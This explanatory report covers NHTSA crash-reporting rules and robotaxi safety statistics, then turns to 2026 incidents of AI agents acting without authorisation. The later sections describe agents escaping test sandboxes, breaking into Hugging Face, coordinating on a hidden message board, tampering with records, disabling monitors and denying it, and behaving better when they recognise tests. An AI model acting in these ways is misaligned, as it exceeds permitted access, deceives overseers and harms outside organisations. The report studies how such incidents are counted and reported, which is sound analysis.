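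NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires the companies it names to report certain crashes, with different rules for two kinds of technology. A *Level 2 driver-assistance system* can steer, brake and accelerate, but a human driver has to pay attention throughout. An *automated driving system* (Levels 3 to 5) does all the driving, at least under some conditions. Waymo's robotaxis, for example, are Level 4 and carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. For both kinds, a crash can be reportable only if the system was on at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. A company that fails to report can be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

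### Who finds out about a crash

A company has to report a crash only once it has "notice" of it, from the vehicle's data, a lawsuit, a news story or any other source. Robotaxis typically send their operators detailed data soon after a crash. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, and NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that some manufacturers may not learn of a crash unless the owner contacts them. Even then, the owner may not mention that the system was on.

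Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks after it happened. It learned of another in Philadelphia after a month, when federal investigators contacted the company. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, cites both cases from the investigators' report, which found that Ford collected data from its cars but had not set up the system to transmit crash data. Consumer Reports wants companies that can monitor their vehicles to be required to look for crashes.

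Tesla had reported over 1,500 crashes by late 2024, including 40 of the 45 fatal ones in NHTSA's data, according to a Reuters investigation summarised in Engadget's *Trump’s team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith pointed out that Tesla has more cars with driver assistance on the road than other companies and collects more crash data in real time. Both its exposure and its recording rate are therefore unusually high.

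### What changed in June 2025

The first versions of the order required companies to report any physical contact involving an automated driving system, according to Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). The amendment took effect on 16 June 2025:

| | Before | Since | What it lowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor damage, automated driving | Report any contact | Report damage above $1,000, or less if the vehicle hit something or was the only one involved | Crash count |
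| Car towed, but no death, hospital trip, airbag deployment or pedestrian struck, driver assistance | Report | No report | Crash count |
| One crash, several companies responsible | Each reports | Usually one reports | Number of reports |
| Updates | At fixed intervals | Only with new information | Number of reports |
| Month without a crash | Report anyway | No report | Number of reports |

Companies now have five days to report a serious crash and until the 15th of the following month to report a minor one, so the latest month's count is incomplete at first. For both kinds of system, companies must still report any crash that involves a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other *vulnerable road user*, so the amendment should have had little effect on those counts.

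Counting reports instead of crashes can produce a large false decline. Teoh and colleagues found that 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024 described only 977 incidents. For example, General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise had both reported each Cruise crash. An analyst who counted records under the old rules and incidents under the new ones would see a 42% fall even if the number of incidents had not changed.

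The $1,000 threshold could have an even larger effect. After removing events that were not crashes, happened off public roads or involved a human driving, Teoh and colleagues were left with 736 crashes. They judged 577 of these too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police, and in 528 of those the automated vehicle had not hit anything. If all 528 caused less than $1,000 of damage and met no other reporting criterion, the new rules would have cut the count by 72%, from 736 to 208.

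The real effect must be smaller, because 63 of the 577 minor crashes involved vulnerable road users and would still be reportable. Automated vehicles also carry expensive sensors in exposed places, so a light bump can cause more than $1,000 in damage.

NHTSA also changed its published charts to classify crashes by which system was on, rather than by whether the vehicle was equipped with automated driving. Older and newer totals therefore measure different things, as with El Salvador's homicide figures.

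NHTSA's data page, which has figures up to May 2026, lists no later amendment. In spring 2026 the agency asked for comments on collecting the reports for three more years. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) describes the agency's July 2026 package, which concerned exemptions from vehicle standards and research towards new standards.

### Rebuilding a comparable series

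To compare the two periods, an analyst can apply the new rules to the old reports:

1. Join the files from before and after 16 June 2025.
2. Keep the latest version of each report and merge reports about the same crash.
3. Keep every crash with a death, a hospital trip, an airbag deployment, a tow or a vulnerable road user.
4. From the rest, keep those in which the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved.
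5. Keep any others with more than $1,000 of damage.

The last step is the hardest because the old reports often record only that a vehicle "sustained minor damage", which could mean a scratched bumper or a broken window. An analyst can calculate the total twice, once with all the unclear cases and once with none, to see how much those cases change it. Alternatively, the analyst can count only crashes serious enough to be reportable under both sets of rules.

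Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, joined the files up to August 2026. The 3,773 reports about automated driving systems came down to 2,450 incidents, 828 from 2021 to 2024 and 1,622 since. Jang also counted the more serious incidents under several fixed definitions. Dividing these counts by the number of months gives:

| Incidents per month | July 2021 – December 2024 | January 2025 – August 2026 | Growth |
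|---|---|---|---|
| All | 19.7 | 81.1 | 4.1 times |
| Injury, airbag or any tow | 5.8 | 40.5 | 7.0 times |
| Injury, airbag or tow of the other vehicle | 2.8 | 13.3 | 4.7 times |
| Injury or airbag | 2.5 | 10.8 | 4.4 times |

The second period includes five and a half months under the old rules, so the table does not isolate the effect of the amendment. But the total did not fall, because far more automated vehicles were on the road. If the higher threshold had any effect, it hid part of the increase in crashes.

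If the threshold had removed most minor crashes, serious ones should have become a larger share of the total. The share of crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment rose only from 12.4% to 13.3%, which could easily be chance. Either the threshold removed few crashes, or its effect was offset by a separate decline in the proportion of crashes that were serious.

Tows are a poor measure of crash severity. In 791 incidents only the automated vehicle was towed, while the other vehicle was towed in 159. Jang explains that companies tow a vehicle that can't resume driving itself, however light the damage. An analyst who defined serious crashes by tows would therefore find a sevenfold increase, while crashes with an injury or airbag deployment increased 4.4-fold.

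### Crashes per mile

NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how far their vehicles drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. Other operators of highly automated vehicles release little or no mileage data, according to Teoh and colleagues.

Waymo reports driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, about 50 million of them by the end of 2024, so its monthly mileage was roughly ten times as high in the later period. The incident counts cover every company and include trips with a human supervisor, so they don't match Waymo's driverless mileage. The reporting threshold also changed between the two periods. Dividing the fourfold growth in incidents by the tenfold growth in mileage therefore gives an unreliable estimate of the change in the crash rate, a 60% fall.

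A valid crash rate needs crashes and miles from the same vehicles. Comparing it with the rate for human drivers also requires a similar threshold for what counts as a crash. Waymo had to report even a scrape, while over half of all US crashes in 2019, including about a third of those with injuries, were not reported to the police, according to a federal estimate that Teoh and colleagues cite.

Researchers account for unreported human crashes in two main ways. They can add an estimate of those crashes to the human figures. If a third of injury crashes go unreported, for example, a police-reported rate of 1.49 per million miles becomes about 2.2. Or they can limit the robotaxi figures to crashes that people would normally report.

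### Waymo and human drivers

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's own researchers, covers 56.7 million miles. It matches the human figures to the vehicle types, road types and places in which Waymo operated. Jang reports that the largest reduction it found was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. An earlier paper by the same group, which covered 7.1 million miles and corrected for unreported human crashes, found 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than the human benchmark.

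The IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues is independent of Waymo, although it uses Waymo's mileage and crash reports. It is a preprint and had not been peer reviewed as of July 2026. The three researchers read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the vehicle had carried no expensive sensors or company name. At least two had to agree, and they included the "maybe" cases. They compared the results with police records from the same urban areas and years, excluding freeways, where driverless Waymos did not operate at the time.

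| Crashes, 2021–2024 | Waymo | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| With nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Hit the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
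| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile. There is far too little evidence on cyclists to show whether Waymo is safer or more dangerous for them.

The result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement of which crashes were minor. Waymo reported 372 driverless crashes, and the researchers excluded 308 of them. With all 372 included, Waymo's rate would have been 7.4 crashes per million miles, 83% higher than that of human drivers. But the true rates would be equal only if people had reported about 139 (45%) of the excluded crashes to the police. An error that large is unlikely, because the companies' reports mention police involvement in only 16% of the crashes that the researchers classed as minor.

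This problem affects injury counts less, but nearly half of the 64 Waymo crashes involved an empty vehicle, so fewer people could get hurt. Of the 33 crashes with someone on board, 15 caused an injury or had an unknown outcome. If the same share applied to all 64, there would have been about 29 such crashes instead of 21. Waymo's rate would still have been about two thirds lower than the human rate.

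Waymo's advantage also varied by city. It had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests this gap may reflect differences in what gets reported to the police. The injury figures support this. In police records, 53% of human drivers' crashes in San Francisco involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix, a difference that would arise if San Francisco's records left out more minor crashes. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in San Francisco and 81% lower in Phoenix.

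Waymo and the human drivers may be matched less closely by road than by city. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo may have driven more on slow streets, but nobody has the data on miles driven at each speed limit that would be needed to correct for that. The study also could not match the two groups by time of day.

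Streetsblog USA argues that average human driving is far too low a standard for automated vehicles. Teoh and colleagues accept that beating the average does not make a vehicle "safe", since the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, but they defend the standard as a comparison with how people actually drive. Waymo welcomed the study as confirmation of its own peer-reviewed work.

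Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with people driving the latest cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. These are liability claims, so they mostly measure harm for which someone holds the vehicle's driver or operator responsible. When Waymo's vehicles were in crashes, they were seldom the ones that hit the other car, which helps explain why claims fell further than crashes.

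The lower crash rate therefore looks real for the places and years studied. Overstated mileage alone could explain it only if Waymo had reported about three times the miles it drove. But these results may not hold in new cities, on freeways or for other companies.

### What the mileage shows about deaths

Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers in the same places were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, 50 million miles would produce an average of 1.1 fatal crashes, and the chance of having none would be about one in three. By the rule of three, the record only rules out, with 95% confidence, a rate above 6 per 100 million miles, which is nearly three times the human rate.

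By June 2026, Waymo had driven far enough that human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over the same distance. Waymo's rate would be significantly lower, by the usual statistical threshold, only if it had been involved in at most one. This includes any fatal crash in which another driver hit a stationary Waymo, because the human figures include such crashes too.

The choice of human baseline also changes the expected number. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a national rate of 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, including freeways. At that rate, the expected number over Waymo's mileage would be three or four instead of six. Using the rate for city streets, or comparing it with a count of vehicles involved rather than deaths, would make Waymo look worse than it should.

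If Waymo's true fatality rate were half that of human drivers on city streets, it would need to drive about 1.2 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing the difference, more than four times its total in June 2026. Waymo's lower rate of injury crashes suggests that deaths should be rarer too, but a rare software failure could kill people without first causing many minor injuries.

### Missing miles and redacted reports

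Cruise, which stopped driverless operations in October 2023, had 141 of the 736 crashes in the IIHS study, and Waymo had 488. Without Cruise's mileage, these numbers do not show which was safer. The researchers judged 35% of Cruise's crashes serious enough to report to the police, compared with 18% of Waymo's. Cruise's share could be higher because it had a higher rate of serious crashes per mile, or because it had a lower rate of minor ones.

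Jang looked for comparisons that don't need mileage. In a rear-end crash between two vehicles, one hits and the other is hit, so human drivers as a group hit the vehicle ahead as often as they are hit from behind. Automated vehicles hit the vehicle ahead 0.12 times for each time another vehicle hit them from behind (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23). Leaving out the company with the most crashes gave 0.14, but the interval widened to between 0 and 0.45.

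This ratio would also be low if automated vehicles braked so abruptly that other drivers often ran into them. However, Waymo's vehicles were hit from behind no more often per mile than human-driven vehicles, and possibly less often. Nobody can check this for companies that don't publish their mileage.

Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the version of the system, whether the vehicle was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the description of the crash. Nearly all the descriptions that Teoh and colleagues read had something removed, and some were blank. Other fields still show the vehicle's speed, its movement and any injury, but often not how badly it was damaged or why the crash happened. IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to ban the removal of whole descriptions and to require every company to report its monthly mileage by location.

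The remaining descriptions are also the companies' own accounts. Jang used a language model to classify them. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other vehicle, but the model identified only 7 of these. It was instructed to ignore fault, but the companies' wording still influenced it.

### Failures without a crash

The order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The count therefore excludes cases where a robotaxi blocks an ambulance, even if the patient dies because of the delay, and cases where one drives into a flooded road and stops without hitting anything.

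Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the head of NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, told companies to fix a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles. Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* reports that Waymo had recently recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway driving after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. Its vehicles had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. A company can have a low crash rate despite all these problems, partly because other people get out of the way.

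Counting such failures would take other records, like fire departments' logs or footage from school buses. Robotaxi miles would also be the wrong measure of exposure. To find out how often robotaxis illegally pass stopped school buses, an analyst needs to know how many stopped school buses they encountered. NHTSA plans to develop tests of how automated vehicles behave in traffic, which could expose a dangerous weakness before it causes a crash.

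## Unauthorized actions by AI agents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. An *AI agent* is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by itself, with tools such as a web browser. Most break-ins by agents became public months after they happened, so any count made before then was far too low. By contrast, American robotaxi companies have to report a serious crash within five days.

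OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking a test called ExploitGym, which required them to attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. Instead, they turned an internal server into a message board, reached the internet through it and looked for answers on other companies' systems. From 11 to 13 July, they took control of parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure.

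### The cases and their dates

The table lists cases from 2026 in which agents entered or tried to enter an outside system, or used one to pass messages. "By" marks the latest possible date.

| Case | Event | Developer found out | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three organisations breached | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI: repository created on Hugging Face with exposed credentials | 26 May | By 26 August | 26 August |
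| OpenAI: attempt on a government website | May | Unclear | 23 September |
| OpenAI: messages on a chemistry wiki | May to July | Unclear | By 9 September |
| OpenAI: messages on a German wiki | By June | Unclear | By 7 September |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare statistics service | June | Unclear | 23 September |
| OpenAI: application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company | 9 July | By 26 August | By 26 August |
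| OpenAI: Hugging Face break-in | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Meta: similar case | Months before publication | Unclear | By 16 September |
| Anthropic: fourth organisation | Unclear | By 10 September | By 10 September |
| Gemini agents run by Trajectory Labs: attempts on Epoch AI's website | 20 October | Unclear | By 16 November |

The first three breaches by Anthropic's models happened in misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The targets were two websites and a cybersecurity company's internal systems, SiliconANGLE reports. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) covers the fourth case. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI all reported their cases months late, according to the Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses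 new AI misalignment incidents*.

Trajectory Labs, a research company, ran the experiment behind the table's entry for Google's model; Google did not. It told about 40 agents to obtain the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to stop. The agents probed the website of Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the real problem set, and impersonated its staff. According to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, Trajectory Labs identified the model as Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

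Some of the cases may share a cause. Irregular, a contractor, builds simulated networks where developers can test their models' hacking skills. In *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies*, a report for the conservative outlet Blaze Media, Centers (2026) says that some of these networks were connected to the real internet and that Irregular was testing models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Simmons (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* that Anthropic blamed its first breaches on the test environment. If one faulty set-up produced several cases, repairing it could lower the count for several developers at once without changing any model.

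### What an observer knew in June and September

None of the cases in the table was public at the end of June, although six of them had already begun.

| Date of the count | Public cases that had begun by 30 June |
|---|---|
| 30 June | 0 |
| 31 July | 1 |
| 31 August | 2 |
| 30 September | 6 |

At midyear, the published record contained no break-ins by AI agents. By the end of September, it contained six cases from that same half-year, and the table as a whole had ten. The cases seem to start in July and peak in September when sorted by publication date, but more of them began in May than in any other month. The OECD's automated incident monitor lists the Hugging Face break-in under 21 July, when OpenAI published it (OECD, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, 2026). If the monitor treats the Medicare case the same way, it will list a June event under September.

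OpenAI staff had seen warning signs much earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents' heavy use crashed the server on 4 July. OpenAI closed some of the security holes and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signals that the company missed or failed to act on.

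Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, three days after it ended. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July. In most of the cases that took longest to emerge, nobody at the target raised a public alarm. Outside researchers traced the German wiki messages, and the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the Medicare case at the United Nations.

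It is unclear when OpenAI learned about the German wiki, where moderators began deleting the agents' pages in June. Fortune (2026) reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site, which would suggest that the company knew and intervened. But SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI employees started visiting only after the activity had ended.

The September count was incomplete too. A person briefed on OpenAI's review estimated in mid-September that the company had found about two dozen cases. More than 15 were public by 25 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*, and the number kept rising as staff searched old logs. OpenAI expected the review to take months. *The Hugging Face Incident* asks how many similar cases would have stayed unknown if law enforcement had not already been investigating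 this one.

An analyst could correct for late reports, as with AI incident databases, but the reporting delay seems to have changed. On 16 September OpenAI introduced a framework for publishing cases of *misalignment*, meaning behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. It aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. One of the first six reports described a case from October 2025, published 11 months later.

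The next cases were published much faster. On 3 October an OpenAI agent switched off safety alerts while repairing a testing system, and on 6 October another removed its own monitor. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI published both cases on 20 October. A correction based on the delays of May and June would therefore overestimate how many October cases were still unpublished.

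The framework sets no deadline for complex cases, including those where OpenAI may need to notify outsiders. Break-ins at other organisations are likely to be among them. Minor internal cases are made public first, so the most recent months may appear to have had fewer and less serious incidents than they did.

### What counts as one case

The number of cases depends heavily on the unit:

| Unit | Number |
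|---|---|
| OpenAI cases public by 25 September | More than 15 |
| OpenAI cases found by the company by mid-September | About 24 |
| Organisations notified by OpenAI by 26 September | More than 100 |
| Agents' edits to the German wiki | More than 15,000 |
| Recorded events in the Hugging Face break-in | More than 17,000 |

TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) counts the organisations warned, while Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) counts 17,000 events. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). One break-in could therefore count as one case, as 700 if each participating agent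 is counted, or as 17,000 if each event is counted.

Any of these units can measure a trend if the analyst uses it consistently. But if a developer reported each affected organisation in one year and each underlying fault in the next, its count could fall from 100 to 24 with no change in its agents.

Severity varies just as much. Fortune (2026) reports that agents edited the chemistry wiki, built by a high-school teacher, close to 30 times, mostly to leave links for one another. Anyone may edit such a site, so some analysts would not call this a break-in. At Hugging Face, agents ran commands on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

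### Pauses in training and testing

After discovering the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI greatly reduced the activities that had led to it. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym completely. By 23 July it had shut down nearly all work with the family of research models most responsible, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main one. It later paused *reinforcement learning*, training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for its latest models intended for release. This pause lasted two weeks, according to the newsletter thezvi. The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

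Fewer agent runs mean lower exposure, so fewer cases should happen even if the remaining agents are just as likely to misbehave. The six cases that began from April to June average two a month. Suppose that this is the normal rate, that developers publish one case in five within a month, and that a pause cuts agent activity by 75%. The Poisson distribution then gives the chance of a month with no published cases:

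| | Expected published cases | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| Normal activity | 0.4 | 67% |
| Activity down 75% | 0.1 | 90% |
| Activity down 75%, models twice as safe | 0.05 | 95% |

A quiet month is likely in all three situations. During the pause, a quiet month is only about 1.05 times as likely with models that have become twice as safe as with models that have not changed. The actual probabilities depend on figures that OpenAI has not published, including how many agent runs it stopped.

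The pauses may have temporarily raised the number of published cases. OpenAI moved staff to security and safety work, and the review of old logs revealed cases from before the pause. A chart of cases by publication date could therefore show a surge in September even though agents had been running less.

OpenAI had also tightened its controls by the time work resumed. It now requires software to monitor the reasoning of its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. It also restricted internet access and built stronger *sandboxes*, the isolated computers in which agents run. If break-ins fall after these changes, outsiders are safer, but the same models might still attack other systems if run with weaker controls.

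### From counts to rates

A count of two dozen cases doesn't show how likely an agent is to misbehave unless we also know the number of runs. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. This means 8% of runs had at least one unsanctioned action, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 14%. Counting runs is better here than counting actions, because an agent that breaks one rule may break several more in the same run.

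With so few runs, only a large improvement would be detectable. If the institute repeated the test with another 122 runs, agents would have to misbehave in two or fewer for the coin-toss test to give a p-value below 0.05. Even if they misbehaved in none, the true rate could still be as high as 2.5% by the rule of three. At that rate, a company with a million similar runs a day would have unsanctioned actions in 25,000 of them.

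The rate of misconduct measured in a test applies only to the conditions of that test. Researchers looking for misconduct choose tasks that tempt agents to cheat, and may switch off safeguards that ordinary users have in place. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI measured how often its models would attack computer infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the models ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software.

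Such a large difference means that a company can lower its overall rate just by changing the mix of runs. Suppose agents misbehave in 1% of runs without safeguards and 0.01% of runs with them:

| | Runs without safeguards | Runs with safeguards | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50.5 |
| Second quarter | 500 | 9,500 | 6.0 |

Cases per run fall by 88%, although neither setting's rate has changed and the number of runs is the same. To avoid mistaking this fall for a safety improvement, an analyst needs a separate rate for each setting.

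Task difficulty also matters. Before the break-in, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the break-in. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved. Removing the unsolved tasks might have prevented most of the trouble without making the agents any less willing to cheat. A measure of exposure should therefore count how often agents face tasks they cannot complete honestly and how long they keep trying.

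OpenAI also published data on how often agents probed their surroundings and sent unauthorised messages to one another during one training run of a model that contributed to the one behind the break-in. Both became more frequent as training went on. The rates come from monitoring software applied to old records, so changes in what staff noticed at the time cannot explain the rise. They are better evidence of a trend than the number of published cases, although they cover only one training run and OpenAI chose to publish them.

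### Falling misconduct in tests

Developers can train models to behave better in tests. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, published a study of training meant to stop *covert actions*, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from the user. The training greatly reduced these actions, but the models also showed more signs of recognising that they were being tested. The researchers found that this recognition made covert actions less common, and they could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to situations a model believes are real.

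A made-up example shows how serious the problem can be:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that the model recognises | 20% | 80% |
| Misconduct in recognised tests | 1% | 1% |
| Misconduct in unrecognised tests | 10% | 10% |
| Measured misconduct | 8.2% | 2.8% |

Measured misconduct falls by two thirds even though the model behaves exactly as before in each kind of test. If the model believes all its ordinary work is real, its misconduct rate with users is still 10%. Researchers can separately examine the runs in which a model shows no sign of recognising the test, but a model may recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning.

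That reasoning is useful evidence only while it accurately reflects what the agent is doing. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, cite research in which developers penalised models for reasoning about cheating. Strong penalties could lead the models to hide their cheating instead of stopping. A monitor that reads the reasoning would then report less cheating, even though the agents cheated as much as before.

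Agents do not always behave better when they notice that a situation is artificial. When the researchers in the Gemini experiment switched the agents to a local copy of Epoch AI's website, some recognised the copy, found the address of the real server and went back to it. A test can therefore underestimate misconduct or shift it to places the testers are not monitoring.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI found that models sometimes tried to erase or alter their own records to hide their cheating from the grader. In the October cases, which involved ordinary work, the agent that removed its monitor told the programmer it had not. OpenAI also found several other cases in which agents had launched software with monitoring switched off. Agents that disable monitors reduce the share of incidents that get recorded, so the misconduct that the count is meant to measure can itself make the count fall.

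OpenAI says it does not yet have "a satisfying explanation" for the October behaviour. The first agent had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat system and treated this as permission to turn off the security team's alerts, which could be an overzealous reading of the instruction. OpenAI is also developing tests of whether models have a particular tendency to evade monitoring, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*.

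OpenAI regards the July break-in as an outlier, which it attributes to impossible tasks, unusual persistence and messages between agents. It argues that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged many of the dangerous actions, and that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. These differences are a good reason not to apply the test's misconduct rate to ordinary ChatGPT use. But OpenAI designed the new monitoring system knowing about this attack, so the system's success on records of the attack does not show how well it would catch a different one. Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment research, said the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding at maximum speed.

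### Are the agents holding back?

A quiet period after the summer would resemble a gang truce in that the harm could stop while the capacity for it remained. But gang leaders in El Salvador chose to reduce killings in return for concessions, whereas OpenAI stopped the agents by shutting down their runs. A prison lockdown is a closer comparison, because prisoners cannot do much harm during one even if they want to.

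Nothing in these cases suggests that agents agreed to behave well for months so that developers would relax their controls. Agents usually begin each task with no memory of earlier ones, which makes such an agreement hard to organise. But a model that behaves better whenever it recognises a test could produce a similar pattern without any plan or agreement, because all its copies would respond to the same cues.

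Over shorter periods, the July agents did coordinate. One asked the others to wait while it prepared to copy data from Hugging Face, and they did. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code until it got the go-ahead on their shared message board. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. The group was less disciplined than a gang, but the board allowed it to pause and resume.

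The board also let the agents keep information from one run to the next. OpenAI's repairs in early July wiped the board, but by 8 July agents had built another. On 19 July agents running a different model found access keys and code that earlier agents had left on the server, and used them to regain administrator rights. Investigators should therefore look for leftover messages and credentials when judging whether a quiet period will last.

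Unlike a government dealing with a gang, developers can delete a model, retrain it, or run the same version thousands of times under different conditions to see what changes its behaviour. But because copies of a model are so similar, a fault in a widely used one can appear in thousands of places on the same day. Gangs are less uniform, since one member may refuse an order that another follows.

### Legal duties to report

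California, New York and the European Union have written reporting duties into law, with different start dates and thresholds:

| | Start | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, as defined by California | 72 hours |
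| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | Serious incidents | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |

New York's start date comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the European dates come from The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), which describes how the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems. Under a separate European rule, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025.

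California's law covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. As Sidhu and colleagues set out, a critical safety incident is one of four things:

- unauthorised access to a model's *weights* (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their theft or alteration, that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
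- a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

The Hugging Face break-in did not kill or injure anyone, so it does not clearly meet any of the first three conditions. The case of the agent that removed its monitor and then denied doing so comes closer to meeting the fourth, but OpenAI would have to report that incident only if it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A state could therefore receive no reports in a year with two dozen break-ins, even if every developer obeyed the law.

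The European definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Like California's first three conditions, it mostly requires that harm has already occurred, so it leaves out near misses. If an agent obtained a hospital's passwords but did not use them, the incident might not count.

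In October 2026 three American agencies published a broader, voluntary definition. It covers significant actions that nobody instructed an agent to take and that compromise its operator's controls. Most of the cases in the table would probably qualify. The Vanguard USA reports that a Senate bill introduced in September, which has not become law, would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report within 72 hours any security incident that poses an acute risk to national security.

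If the reporting duties work, the number of reported cases should rise at first. Developers will report some cases that they would previously have kept private, and will search harder because they may face a penalty for missing one. From January 2027, a developer may have to report the same case in both California and New York, so adding the two states' totals would count it twice, as with Cruise's robotaxi crashes.

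A low count in the first year could mean that few cases met the high threshold, or that developers missed cases or chose not to report them. A count that rises and later falls is easier to interpret if the authorities also know how hard developers searched for cases. Protecting people who report, as American pilots are protected, would help. OpenAI lets any employee flag a case, but its safety and technical staff decide whether to publish it.

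### Data for a valid trend

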